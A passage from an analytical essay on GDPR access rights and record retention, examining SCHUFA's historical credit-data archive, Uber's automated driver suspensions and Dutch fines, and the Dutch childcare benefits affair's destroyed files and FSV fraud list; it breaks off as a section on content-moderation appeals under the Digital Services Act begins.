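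Banks, telecoms firms, energy suppliers, large retailers, payment services and other companies can order such tests for their own customers and receive the resulting scores. The reporters sent dozens of enquiries to such companies, and three confirmed that they had used historical SCHUFA data: a bank, a payment service and an energy supplier. Many others gave evasive answers or none.

People who ask SCHUFA for a copy of their data do not receive any of this. Shortly before the reports appeared, SCHUFA said in a published statement that it does not list historical data separately in the copy under Article 15. It explained that consumers mainly want to know their current creditworthiness and which data affect their score. Janal told NDR that this was nonsense and that the right of access naturally covers historical data.

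The Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb sent SCHUFA a formal warning on 26 August, demanding that it stop storing data beyond the stated periods, include historical data in its answers to access requests, and disclose what it does with that data. noyb also began collecting names for a possible class action. It counts about 1.6 million people a year who received incomplete answers, and estimates typical damages at €500 each. Damages for one year's requests would then total €800 million, compared with the maximum fine of €20 million that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch wants the regulator to impose. A court may well award much less, or nothing to people who can't show they suffered harm.

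SCHUFA responded the same day, saying it would defend its practice in court, according to MLex's *Schufa defends controversial credit database despite Noyb allegations* (2026). On 10 September, noyb announced that the deadline in its warning had passed, that SCHUFA had rejected the allegations, and that noyb would now file for an injunction.

The Hessian data protection commissioner, Alexander Roßnagel, has known about the tests for longer than the public. Since spring 2025, his office has been examining their legal basis and whether SCHUFA must include the data in access copies. It told NDR that the procedure was not finished and declined to comment further while it continued. noyb calls the authority notoriously inactive. The authority knew that SCHUFA's answers to access requests might be incomplete, but for more than a year it did not warn the people making them, who by noyb's count numbered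 over a million in that time.

### SCHUFA's defence

SCHUFA published its reply on 24 July under a headline promising the truth about the "alleged" shadow database. It objects to the word database. In its account there is a productive holding, from which it answers about 350,000 enquiries a day, and a separate archive. It cannot alter the archived records, for audit reasons, and they have no influence on anybody's current score. Only authorised employees have access. PPC Land lists the five purposes that SCHUFA gives for the archive:

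- to meet its duties of control and documentation towards data protection authorities and courts
- to comply with the legal requirements for developing scores
- to assure the quality of scores
- to help banks meet the requirements of their supervisors
- research and development.

SCHUFA adds that it keeps no record in the archive for more than ten years, and data on a bank's credit enquiry for five years at most. It acknowledges passing on personal data in one case, when a company tests a new score before using it. The company receives the scores but not the underlying data. Contracts restrict the scores to testing, and the company must delete them afterwards.

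Tim Wybitul, a lawyer commissioned by SCHUFA, makes the legal argument. He accepts that a company must delete data once it no longer needs them for its purposes. But the tests check whether the scores are correct, which he considers an important and legitimate purpose. On his view, the three-year period ends the data's use in the current score but not their other uses.

### Does checking a score require all this data?

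Part of this argument is right. An untested score can harm the people it describes, and a backtest needs old data. Without that data, SCHUFA would have to introduce a new score and wait some years to find out whether it works, while lenders either used it or stayed with the older one. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and SCHUFA is correct that data can lawfully be kept after their first purpose ends if another valid purpose remains.

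Janal accepts that keeping some old data to check a score's reliability may be lawful, but thinks a much smaller dataset would do. A simple calculation supports her view for a general test. Suppose 2% of the people with a certain score fail to pay. A random sample of 100,000 such people would normally show a rate between about 1.9% and 2.1%, which is precise enough to tell a good score from a bad one. The archive covers about 680 times as many people as that sample.

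The best reply to Janal comes from Manfred Puckhaber, a consultant who advises banks. In banking.vision's *The SCHUFA shadow database* (2026), he argues that a bank can't rely on SCHUFA's general statement that the new score works. A bank that uses its own rating procedure has to show its supervisor that the score separates good from bad payers among its own customers, normally over at least five years. The bank holds only the old scores, so SCHUFA has to identify those customers in its archive and calculate what their new scores would have been on past dates. SCHUFA couldn't do this with anonymous data, though Puckhaber notes that it could use such data to develop its own models.

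A sample would not help such a bank. If the bank has 20,000 borrowers, a sample of one person in 680 would contain about 29 of them, and at a default rate of 2% it would expect fewer than one default. Puckhaber's argument therefore defeats the simple version of Janal's proposal, but not a more careful version in which SCHUFA keeps identifiable old data only on the borrowers of banks that need them for an approved rating procedure. His argument from banking supervision does not apply to energy suppliers, retailers and phone companies. If they want to know how well the new score works on their customers, a test on a sample ought to be good enough.

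The purpose also has no natural end, because SCHUFA will presumably want to test another new score one day, and the same data will be useful then. SCHUFA chose the ten-year limit itself. The industry's own code of conduct had the same weakness, and in 2023 the Court set it aside and compared the interests directly.

SCHUFA can fairly answer that the comparison has a different result here, because an archived debt doesn't lower anybody's current score. But this depends on how companies use the test results they receive. Claudio Zeitz-Brandmeyer of the consumer federation fears that they will be tempted to use the historical scores for real credit decisions. Puckhaber calls this unrealistic, since no company would rely on outdated information when current information is available. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a debt that somebody paid off six years ago may still help predict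 risk, and the current score leaves it out only because SCHUFA's published rules require it. An old score could therefore give a lender information that the current one doesn't. There is no evidence that any company has misused the old scores, and no sign that anyone outside these companies is checking.

### Why the people concerned can't see it

Even if the tests justify keeping the whole archive, they don't justify withholding it from the people concerned, because a backtest works just as well if those people know what SCHUFA holds on them. Puckhaber defends the storage but finds the refusal of access particularly unconvincing. He warns that any company could avoid the right of access by declaring some of its data to be for internal use.

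The wording of the law supports the same conclusion. Article 15 covers personal data that a controller is processing, and the GDPR's definition of processing includes mere storage. Neither provision depends on what SCHUFA assumes consumers mainly want to know. German law makes an exception for data that a company keeps only because a retention rule forbids deletion, or only for backup or data protection checks. The exception applies only if answering an access request would take disproportionate effort and technical measures prevent any other use. An archive that SCHUFA uses to calculate scores for its customers hardly qualifies.

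Leaving old debts off the standard copy could protect tenants who show it to landlords, since a landlord might reject them over debts from eight years ago. This is a more sympathetic reason for the omission, although SCHUFA has not relied on it. But SCHUFA could also protect these tenants by sending the historical data in a separate document, or only to people who ask for them.

The archive is valuable to somebody who wants to challenge an old refusal. SCHUFA says the archive holds the data it sent to a bank and the score it calculated, in a form that nobody can alter, for up to five years. That is most of what the loan applicant would need to prove that SCHUFA had attributed her namesake's debt to her. SCHUFA keeps these records partly for its legal defence, so if she sued, it could use records of her case that it left out when she asked for her data. Raphael Rohrmoser, a lawyer who follows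 the litigation, has asked whether the information SCHUFA gave courts in earlier lawsuits about access and erasure was always accurate.

The GDPR's rules on restriction of processing already provide a model for this kind of storage. Under them, SCHUFA would keep the data but could use them for little besides legal claims. The rules also allow use for important reasons of public interest. A bank's duty to its supervisor might just qualify, but demonstrating a new product's quality to a retailer would not. An archive run on these terms would let people contest old decisions while preventing most of the uses that its critics object to.

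The campaign against the archive could make it harder to contest past credit decisions. AlgorithmWatch's petition, which had more than 145,000 signatures by late August, calls for SCHUFA to delete the archive immediately. The group also wants SCHUFA to give people full information, and offers a form for requesting their historical data. If SCHUFA deleted the archive first, a person refused a loan in 2023 would lose what may be the only surviving copy of the data behind the refusal. Members of a class action would also find it harder to show that SCHUFA had held old data on them when it answered their requests. noyb also demands both an end to the excessive storage and full answers to access requests. These demands only work together if SCHUFA answers the requests before deleting the data.

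## Uber: drivers suspended by software

The ride-hailing company Uber both collected the data on its drivers and decided who could drive, whereas SCHUFA could argue that it only supplied a score and that a bank made the decision. Uber's drivers get trips only through its app, so they lose that income at once when Uber suspends their accounts. Dutch courts and the Dutch data protection authority have dealt with these suspensions for more than five years, and much of the dispute has been about what Uber could prove about its own decisions.

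### How software suspended a driver

From 2018 to 2022, Uber's software tracked drivers' behaviour and passenger ratings. It temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. Low ratings could also lead to a temporary deactivation, or to a permanent one if they persisted. The Dutch data protection authority found no human involvement in any of these decisions, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from its French counterpart, CNIL.

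Uber told drivers very little about why it closed their accounts. Those who later sued had received a notice that Uber had closed their accounts because they had committed fraud. Nobody at Uber contacted them personally or heard their side, according to *April 2023*, a case summary by WageIndicator, a foundation that collects information on work and pay. Uber also ruled out reactivating the accounts, according to *Uber judgment*, an analysis by the law firm BDK Advokati. Six drivers in a related case asked for more information and received only a PDF with a general description of the data involved, WageIndicator reports.

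A notice like this is hard to answer. Suppose a driver takes a long detour around a closed road, and the software treats it as an attempt to raise the fare. He could probably clear himself with a news report about the closure, but only if he knew which trip the software had flagged. The loan applicant at least knew which application the lender had refused.

### The Amsterdam rulings

The drivers, mainly from Britain, sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange supported them.

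The drivers lost at first. Uber told the district court in 2021 that its software only flagged possible fraud. It said a specialised team then investigated, using internal protocols and its own experience, and could deactivate an account only if two employees agreed. The law firm De Clercq reports that the court relied on this explanation when it found meaningful human intervention and dismissed the claim.

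On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view, in three linked judgments on Uber and its competitor Ola Cabs. Uber argued that its risk team in Kraków had manually investigated each case after a fraud signal. The court held that Uber had not shown this to be much more than a "purely symbolic act", in words quoted by the barrister Turner (2023). The court had no examples or figures showing that the team had contacted drivers after a first warning and a temporary block, then decided their cases based on those conversations. It therefore treated the fraud deactivations as solely automated decisions.

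Uber gave both courts much the same account of its review, but the appeal judges seem to have differed in wanting evidence of it. The lack of a review log hurt Uber in Amsterdam because the company had to prove that its review was real. A missing log would have hurt the loan applicant instead if she had had to prove that the review of her refusal was a formality. This is how the GDPR's accountability principle should work, but it only helps to establish who or what made the decision. A company that has lost its evidence of the alleged fraud does not have to accept that the driver was honest.

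Metikoš (2023), a legal researcher at the University of Amsterdam, notes in the commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the Amsterdam court refused one driver's request and held that people have a right to an explanation of the logic behind a decision only if the decision was fully automated. Metikoš finds the court's reading of the GDPR's wording unconvincing and prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for such an explanation although the decision was not fully automated. Under the Amsterdam reading, a company that adds a genuine human reviewer no longer has to explain how its algorithm influenced that reviewer, even if the reviewer nearly always agreed with it. The driver could still get a copy of his own data.

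### What Uber had to hand over

The court ordered Uber to give the deactivated drivers the personal data behind its decisions, so that they could check whether the data were correct and whether Uber had used them lawfully. Uber also had to name the factors in the decision and their relative weight at an aggregate level. The explanation had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons. The driver with the detour would receive the data on that trip and learn that unusual routes counted heavily towards suspicion, but would not receive the formula.

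Uber and Ola objected that this would expose their trade secrets. The court found that withholding everything was neither proportionate nor necessary, since the companies could provide part of the information. In the related case on access, drivers had also asked how Uber matches them with passengers, sets fares in advance and calculates average ratings. The court largely granted the requests and ordered Uber to comply within one month of being served with the order or face a penalty. It added that a PDF is not the structured, machine-readable format that the GDPR requires when people want to take their data elsewhere.

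Uber did not fully comply. In October 2023 the district court found that it still had not explained to two drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal, the automated part of its decisions. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement from the union that backed the drivers, reports that Uber had supplied more information only about the human review that the appeal court had already dismissed. The penalty was €4,000 a day, so the €584,000 total covers 146 days. The judge refused to cap the penalty and thought Uber might be withholding information deliberately to protect its business model.

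### A fine for obstructing access

The Dutch authority's first decision arose from a separate complaint in France. In June 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the CNIL on behalf of 21 Uber drivers, and about 150 others joined later. The CNIL passed the case to the Netherlands. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023) fined Uber €10 million on 11 December 2023.

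Part of the fine was for making it hard for drivers to get a copy of their data. To reach the request form, a driver had to open the app's menu and choose "Help", "Account and app issues", "Legal concerns", "Request your personal Uber data" and then "Submit a privacy inquiry". Uber argued that an average driver could manage this. The authority agreed that layered menus can make sense on a small phone screen, but found that the number of steps and their unhelpful labels together made the form too hard to reach. Uber fixed this in February 2022 by adding a privacy centre to the app.

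Drivers who found the form received their data as CSV files, which store a table as lines of text with commas between the values. In countries that write decimals with a comma, such as France, a spreadsheet program may not split those lines into columns, and Uber did not explain what to do in that case. It provided a 26-page guide to the values, but only in English. Uber said French drivers could read it because their licensing exam tests basic English. The authority answered that a candidate could pass the exam with a poor English score, and that basic English was not enough for 26 pages about telematics and device data. Uber added translations in June 2022.

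The authority also objected to what Uber told drivers about retention periods. In its 2019 privacy statement, Uber said it would keep data for as long as the driver had an account, and longer if necessary for safety, security or fraud prevention. In the 2021 version, it added that it generally kept drivers' accounts and data for at least seven years after a deletion request, because of legal requirements. Uber argued that its periods varied by purpose, country, type of user and sometimes city, so a full list would add dozens or even hundreds of pages. The authority accepted that Uber could state criteria instead of periods. But people have to be able to work out from those criteria how long Uber will keep their data, and its general reference to necessity did not allow that.

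A driver who wants to challenge a decision needs to know when his data will be deleted to tell how long he has to request them. The authority rated both breaches as low in severity and saw no sign of substantial harm, although it noted that some 120,000 drivers were active in Europe at the time. It is hard to know how the authority could have seen such harm, since drivers who gave up looking for the form, or could not read the files, would have had little reason to report it.

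### The €825 million fine

The same French complaint led to a much larger fine for the suspensions themselves. The decision is dated 17 August 2026, and the authority published it four days later. The European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, lists 171 complainants, one fewer than the earlier decision, and covers incidents from 2018 to 2022. The authority found that Uber had broken the GDPR's ban on fully automated decisions by deactivating accounts over suspected fraud and low ratings, and that it had not told drivers enough about these decisions. Uber has since ended both practices.

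PPC Land calculates that the fine equals about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025. The maximum is 4%. Only one GDPR fine has been larger, the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023.

Uber has appealed. According to Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026), it calls the fine disproportionate and says its policies include human review and a way for drivers to dispute decisions. It also says the suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivation. The claim about deactivation contradicts the authority's finding on persistently low ratings, and the court will need evidence to settle it. Uber's point that the suspensions were brief is a weaker defence, because a driver who depends on the app can lose a week's rent in a few days, but it is relevant to the size of the fine.

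### Judging decisions up to eight years old

By the time of the fine, the oldest suspensions were about eight years old. The published summaries do not identify the records that the authority examined, but its finding gives some indication of what they were. The authority concluded that Uber's process involved no human. It did not have to decide whether a particular driver had cheated, which would have required different evidence.

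| What someone wants to establish | Main evidence | Effect if Uber has deleted the driver's file |
|---|---|---|
| Software suspended drivers without a human decision | Design of the system, instructions to staff | Small, since little of this is personal data |
| Nobody properly reviewed this driver's case | Review log, messages to the driver | Uber may be unable to prove that a review took place |
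| The fraud accusation was false | Fraud signal, trip, location and payment data | The driver has only his own records |
| The low rating was undeserved | Individual reviews and the trips behind them | The driver has only his own records |

A regulator can therefore condemn a process years after it harmed people, when they can no longer prove that the accusations against them were false. The fine goes to the Dutch state and does not restore anyone's account or clear anyone's name.

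In Uber's case, the individual files may well have survived too. A driver who lost his account in 2018 and immediately asked for deletion would, under the seven-year rule, have had data on file until at least 2025, five years after the complaint reached the CNIL. A privacy statement doesn't prove that Uber kept each fraud signal, but by ADCU's account of the penalty case, Uber cited security and trade secrets as its reasons for withholding information and did not say the data was gone. The long retention period, which many privacy advocates would object to, probably helped these drivers. While the appeal lasts, Uber also has a reason to keep such files, because it wants to show that humans made the permanent decisions.

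Passengers' data are less likely to remain available as evidence. Uber generally deleted them within 90 days of a deletion request, unless it needed them for purposes such as fraud prevention. If Uber suspends a driver over one passenger's complaint and that passenger then closes her account, the driver's file may still contain the accusation, with no way to trace it to its source.

### Access requests as a way to gather evidence

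In an ordinary lawsuit, each side may have to wait for a judge to order the other to disclose documents. An access request lets a driver ask for a copy of his data before he sues, free of charge and without giving reasons. He can then compare the copy with his own evidence, such as his phone's location history or his payment receipts. If Uber recorded him in two places at once, he has found the kind of false input that would overturn the decision.

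The copy has several weaknesses as evidence. The company has a month or more to respond, and the driver may have no income from the app during that time. Going to court takes far longer. The first Amsterdam judgment on access came in March 2021, after drivers had received a few digital files that they thought revealed too little (WageIndicator, *March 2021*). Two and a half years later, a judge was still fining Uber for withholding explanations.

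The data the driver receives may also be incomplete. He is entitled to his own personal data, not the passenger's, so Uber may have to black out details that identify a passenger. A company can leave out whole categories of data, as SCHUFA did with its archive, and the driver has no easy way to notice. Because a request can't bring back deleted data, a driver who wants his account erased should ask for his copy first.

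Drivers can partly overcome these limits by acting together. The loan applicant could not prove that the model was wrong about people like her, because she had no right to other borrowers' data. But each driver can request his own file and give it to a union or a group such as Worker Info Exchange. If a hundred drivers do this and none of their files contains a note by a human reviewer, that is much better evidence that human review was missing than one such file would be, and no driver has to disclose anyone else's data. The drivers who volunteer are not a random sample, so their files are better evidence that a practice exists than of how common it is.

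### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes to EU digital law called the Digital Omnibus. Two of the changes would affect the rules the drivers relied on.

The Commission would reword Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may take automated decisions. The conditions would still be contract, law and explicit consent, but a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. According to PPC Land, the analysis of Uber's suspensions would have been different under this wording. That is plausible for suspected fraud, since Uber could argue that it has to stop a fraudulent account within minutes. It is much less plausible for persistently low ratings, because Uber had time to have someone review them. The new wording would not affect the finding that Uber did not inform drivers properly.

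The change would also matter for a collective claim that Worker Info Exchange's Dutch foundation has brought against Uber. In court documents published by Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website, the foundation argues that Uber breaks Article 22 by letting software assign trips and set drivers' pay for each one. No company could have a person make each of those decisions, so Uber would have a better chance under the new wording of arguing that the software is necessary.

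Companies would still have to let people contest a decision made under the contract or consent conditions and obtain human intervention. They would have less reason to keep proof that a human was involved from the start. A person's chances of a successful challenge would depend more on the later review, and therefore on whether the company had kept the inputs.

The proposed change to access requests could do more damage to evidence-gathering. Companies could refuse a request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. They would also need only reasonable grounds to believe that a request is excessive, whereas today they must prove it. A driver who wants to check a fraud accusation should still get his data, since correcting false data is a central purpose of data protection. A driver who wants his trip records to claim unpaid wages might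 not. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a patient could demand his dental records in order to sue his dentist. The Dutch authority, in its €10 million decision, said access should be protected partly because it is useful in civil proceedings.

For businesses, a request can mean that staff must search years of messages and black out other people's names, and some people make requests mainly to put pressure on an opponent. The existing rule on excessive requests already covers the worst cases. When the proposal appeared, noyb objected that an employer could refuse to give an employee records of her working hours because she wanted them for a pay dispute. ADCU had made a similar argument in 2023, saying that a British bill would weaken both of the rights the drivers had used in Amsterdam. That bill failed, but its successor loosened the British rules. Since February 2026, companies there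 may take most significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards (Rijo 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*).

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on the data protection part of the package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The GDPR will change only if the Council and the European Parliament agree on a single text.

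Drivers have a protection that loan applicants lack. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account. ADCU's general secretary, James Farrar, warned in 2023 that the directive would be a "paper tiger" unless governments enforced it. Enforcing it would require an inspector to find out whether a person really made the decision, and for that the inspector would need the kind of record that Uber could not produce in Amsterdam.

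## The Dutch childcare benefits affair: files destroyed and a blacklist kept too long

The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, used software to choose many of the families it checked for benefit fraud, but officials decided whether to stop a family's benefit and demand the money back. By an early estimate, it wrongly accused about 26,000 parents between 2005 and 2019, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros in childcare benefit. More than 69,000 people have since applied for compensation. The authority destroyed thousands of files it should have kept, which some of these people might have needed. It also kept a list of suspected fraudsters longer than its own rules allowed, and many people could learn they were on it only because a copy survived.

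### How families came to be checked

The list was the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (Fraud Signalling Facility), or FSV, a database that the tax authority used from November 2013 to February 2020. It held about 540,000 entries on at least 244,273 people and some 30,000 business owners. The entries included anonymous tips, odd-looking tax returns, established frauds and requests for information from other government bodies. About 10% of them concerned benefits, and most of the rest concerned taxes.

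The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the list in *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021). Selection rules flagged suspicious benefit applications for employees to check by hand. These employees could look the applicant up in FSV, and an entry could be a reason to give an application to an employee instead of letting it pass automatically. In 2013 the tax authority also used FSV to supply data for its new risk model for benefits, so old suspicions probably influenced which new applications the model flagged.

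Most of these were therefore not automated decisions in the strict sense. But a parent who wanted to challenge one still needed to know what the official had seen, which was hard to find out. When a tip or a selection rule led tax officials to question somebody, the letters they sent did not mention FSV. A 2017 work instruction told staff who were considering a fine to remove from the file any documents that could identify an informant. Protecting informants is a fair aim, but the person facing the fine saw an incomplete file without knowing it.

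In some cases, the tax authority also automatically refused payment plans to people with benefit debts because they were listed in FSV. FSV had almost no links to other systems, so an employee may have looked up the name and applied a fixed rule, with much the same effect on the person refused.

### The destroyed appeal files

A parent who disagreed with a decision first lodged an objection with the benefits department, Toeslagen. If that failed, she could appeal to a court and then to the Council of State, the highest administrative court. The department kept a paper file on each appeal. It scanned most incoming post, but forwarded post from the courts unopened and never scanned it.

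In June 2020 an employee asked Doc-Direkt, the government's archive service, for an appeal file from 2012 on behalf of the compensation team. Doc-Direkt replied that it had destroyed the file. In a set of internal notes, *Voortijdige vernietiging beroepsdossiers* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2020), officials reconstructed what had happened.

The benefits department's files should have been kept for 12 years after the benefit ended. But the department had no retention schedule of its own until 2015, so it archived its appeal files using a template from the tax side, in which the code 9999 meant that a file should be kept indefinitely. The tax side later set a seven-year limit for files with that code, apparently without noticing that some belonged to the benefits department. When the department got its own schedule, staff corrected the retention periods for the digital archive but forgot the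 paper archive. Doc-Direkt's employees chose boxes to destroy by number and did not check which department had sent them.

These files should have been kept even under the tax side's retention schedule. Its seven-year retention period began only once an official had reported that a file was no longer current, and the benefits department never made such reports.

The best count is in Snels and Van Huffelen's *Vragen van het lid Snels (GroenLinks) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2020), an exchange between a member of parliament and Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary responsible for benefits:

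| Year of destruction | Files destroyed | Year the archive received them |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 144 | 2013–2014 |
| 2019 | 1,707 | 2010–2011 |
| 2020 | 7,087 | 2011–2014 |
| Total | 8,938 | |

These figures contradict what Van Huffelen had told parliament a month earlier. In Omtzigt and Van Huffelen's *Vragen van het lid Omtzigt (CDA) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2020), she wrote that every file archived from 2013 onwards still existed. By the later count, 5,340 of the destroyed files had reached the archive in 2013 or 2014, and only 32 from those years survived. The later count is probably right, because it is more detailed and its numbers add up. If so, the seven-year limit doesn't fully explain the losses, because by the ministry's description of that limit, files received in 2013 should have been kept until 2021.

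The timing of the 2020 destruction looked bad. The tax authority ordered it on 5 November 2019, and on 29 November Van Huffelen's predecessor sent parliament a list of 15,085 court cases about childcare benefit. Parents or the authority had withdrawn 4,468 of them. The member of parliament Pieter Omtzigt suspected that officials had often given in just before a hearing to avoid a ruling against them. Van Huffelen denied that this was the aim and said officials gave in when they saw that the parent was right. She had no figures on how often this happened, and the appeal files were an obvious place to look. She also reported that nobody had found any sign of a warning against the destruction. The notes point to confusion rather than a cover-up, but the harm to a parent who needed the file was the same either way.

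The loss was serious but partial. The department still had the objection files, and it could normally retrieve applications and decisions from its systems. It had lost the court correspondence, its own written defences and any evidence parents had first produced in court. It had stored court rulings digitally only from 2012. If a mother had sent the judge receipts in 2011 to prove that she had paid her childminder, the department could still show that it had reclaimed her benefit, but it might no longer have the receipts showing that this was wrong.

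The department planned to ask the courts for copies. Officials noted that if the courts had kept their files for a much shorter time, only the parents could fill the gaps. In September 2020 Van Huffelen still could not say whose files were gone. There is therefore no record of how many parents received less compensation, or none, because of the destruction.

The ministry reported the destruction to the data protection authority as a data breach, since unwanted loss of personal data counts as one. Officials reasoned that the ministry had to inform parents seeking compensation, because they ran a high risk of financial loss. But the officials also noted that Van Huffelen had promised such parents the benefit of the doubt, which arguably removed the high risk and with it the legal duty to inform them. This is a poor argument, because a parent who doesn't know her file is gone can hardly insist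 on the promise. The officials added that political considerations and good administration might still call for informing people.

### The fine for FSV

On 7 April 2022 the data protection authority fined the finance minister €3.7 million over FSV. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022) divides the sum among six violations:

- €1 million for having no legal basis for the list
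- €750,000 for not defining its purpose
- €750,000 for inaccurate and outdated entries
- €500,000 for poor security
- €450,000 for consulting the internal privacy officer too late
- €250,000 for keeping data too long.

The last amount would have been €750,000, but the authority reduced it because the violation overlapped with the missing legal basis. The minister accepted the findings. The fine did not concern the destroyed appeal files.

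The inaccuracies had two causes. For a time, employees in the benefits department and the department for private taxpayers ticked a box marked "fraud" when nobody had established fraud. Tax officials also generally did not record the results of investigations in FSV, so people they had cleared remained suspects. One employee told the investigators that nine times out of ten, staff did not believe tips of the "my neighbour has a big car" kind. Such tips went into FSV anyway, and some employees could see only that a person was listed, not why. Recording that officials had cleared a person would have protected that person better than any retention period.

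The tax authority told the investigators that it should have kept entries for seven years. Some went back to 2000, because the authority had copied them from an older system called Dagboek PIT and deleted nothing on schedule. On 27 February 2020, it switched FSV off and erased 279,332 entries, 52% of the total, all from before 2014. Journalists had been asking about the list since early February, and the broadcaster RTL revealed it the next day.

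After the investigation, the tax authority changed its position and said that seven years applied only to information requests and 12 years to everything else. The data protection authority called the schedule unclear and found a violation on either reading. But if the 12 years ran from the date of entry, only about 16,000 entries were overdue in February 2020, and the clean-up would have erased more than 260,000 too early. The tax authority had also applied the tax schedule to FSV's benefits entries, a mistake similar to the one that had led to the destruction of parents' appeal files.

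### Why the list had to survive

A back-up made before the clean-up saved the erased entries, and the data protection authority received a copy in July 2020. The people listed also needed the back-up, because while FSV was in use, even those who made access requests did not learn that they were on it and so could not ask for a correction or object. If the clean-up had been final, the tax authority could have complied with storage limitation and still left people whose only entries were old permanently unaware of them.

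In 2021 parliament asked the government to tell everyone on the list that they were on it, and why. Belastingdienst's *Burgers informeren over hun FSV-registratie en de reden daarvan* describes how the tax authority did this. The authority kept the data only for research and legal purposes, much as restriction of processing would require. By September 2023 it had sent 276,661 letters. It could not send about 23,000 others, mostly because it had no address or the person had died.

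Employees had typed the reasons into free-text fields, so the project team searched about 340,000 entries for 3,848 keywords and examined a fifth of the entries by hand. In 17,641 letters, the team could at first give only "Dagboek PIT", the name of the old system, as the reason. Further research found an actual reason for 2,124 of these. Keeping a record for many years is of little use if nobody wrote down the reason for it, as in the other 15,500 or so cases.

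The tax authority also tried to work out whom the list had harmed. Of about 267,000 people, it concluded that 17,000 had experienced effects because of FSV, 137,000 had experienced none, and 113,000 had experienced effects, such as a corrected tax return, that had other causes. The last figure is somewhat doubtful because FSV's log did not record which entries an employee had viewed. The tax authority therefore cannot use the log to show that an official who corrected someone's return had not first seen that person's entry. The government proposed €375 for non-material harm.

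The management team aims to close the project in a way that preserves the data but prevents further harm. In Belastingdienst's *Verslag MT meets project Stop FSV 1 augustus 2024* (2024), it promised to ensure that employees still cannot tell who was on the list. Staff planned to gather the data in one place and obtain written declarations that other copies were gone. Belastingdienst's *Verslag MT meets Stop FSV 20 juni 2024* (2024) schedules a final closing note for 2030, when the period for claiming damages ends.

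Restricting access to documents can cause searches to miss them. Around 2019 the tax authority moved old files into a "data vault" to limit staff access and prevent wrongful destruction. According to notes from the Ministerie van Financiën (2026), officials reported in July 2025 that the vault might contain documents about the benefits affair. Late that year it emerged that the authority had failed to give documents to a parliamentary inquiry, because the search for the inquiry had skipped the type of link that staff left in place of each moved file.

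### Compensation without complete proof

When records are missing, a compensation scheme has to decide who bears the consequences. The ministry's officials considered this in July 2020 and chose a middle course. The parent would still have to make her claim plausible, but if the department had wrongly destroyed her file, it could accept weaker evidence. They rejected a reversed burden of proof, under which the department would have to accept a claim unless it could disprove it. The mother who had sent her receipts to the judge would fare as follows:

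| Rule | Other records fit her account | No other records survive |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary burden of proof | She may still lose without the receipts | She loses |
| Benefit of the doubt, as the officials proposed | She probably wins | She probably loses |
| Reversed burden of proof | She wins unless the department disproves her claim | She wins |

Van Huffelen had promised that parents would "always" get the benefit of the doubt, and later that they would suffer no negative consequences. The officials' approach is narrower. It helps parents less the more data the department has lost, and a parent about whom no data survive gets nothing from it.

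Their reason was that the government should pay only people whose right to compensation is sufficiently established. This is a fair concern, since a missing file proves nothing about the parent's case, and the cost could have been high. If the government had paid the €30,000 minimum it later set for victims on each of the 8,938 files, the total would have been about €268 million. That is an upper limit, because some of those people would have qualified anyway and some files may have concerned other benefits. But the ordinary rule lets the organisation that lost the evidence gain from losing it. A reversal limited to people who could be shown to have gone to court would have been a reasonable compromise, and the department's own list of court cases could have helped identify them.

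Parents receive at least €30,000 without having to prove their losses, but only if the scheme recognises them as victims. According to a February 2026 letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, the scheme had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications by the end of 2025. Recognised victims had received €40,400 on average.

Parents who lost more can claim additional damages. Those who went through a foundation that starts from their own account of what happened received €72,937 on average, against about €26,000 from the committee that assesses actual damage. The government says the two routes attract different parents, so the gap can't be attributed to the foundation's lighter burden of proof alone.

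In a March 2026 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, the state secretary described a single system of fixed amounts for additional damages, which uses indicators such as how much a parent repaid and for how long. The system spares most parents from documenting a job or a home they lost ten years ago. But if a parent repaid less than €2,000 a year over one or two years, or the authority quickly reversed its demand, the system does not presume any damage and she has to provide further support for her claim. This is hard on a parent who was evicted because she repaid €1,800, since she still needs old documents.

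Parents also still had trouble getting the surviving files. In March 2024 the government reported that it had cleared the backlog in supplying them (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2024). Yet in its 2025–26 session the lower house debated the disadvantage parents face because the tax authority does not give them their files (Tweede Kamer, *Toeslagenouders die benadeeld worden omdat hun dossiers niet worden verstrekt*). At the end of 2025, 8,703 objections were still undecided. In April and May 2026, after the 31 March deadline, 286 parents applied for additional damages. Officials weigh the interests in each case before refusing a late application.

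## Content moderation: appeals over removed posts and closed accounts

The Dutch benefits department mistakenly destroyed thousands of files that it had to keep for 12 years. Social media companies in the EU, by contrast, must let users complain about a removed post or a closed account for at least six months, but in most cases no rule makes them keep the post or the account for that long. Users often have no copy of their own, because they wrote the post in the company's app and lose access to everything when the company closes their account.

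### One removed post under the Digital Services Act

The right to complain comes from the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, which has applied in full since February 2024. Suppose a Belgian gardener posts a photo of her poppies on Facebook with the caption "seeds to swap", and on 1 March software removes the post because it classifies it as an offer of drugs.

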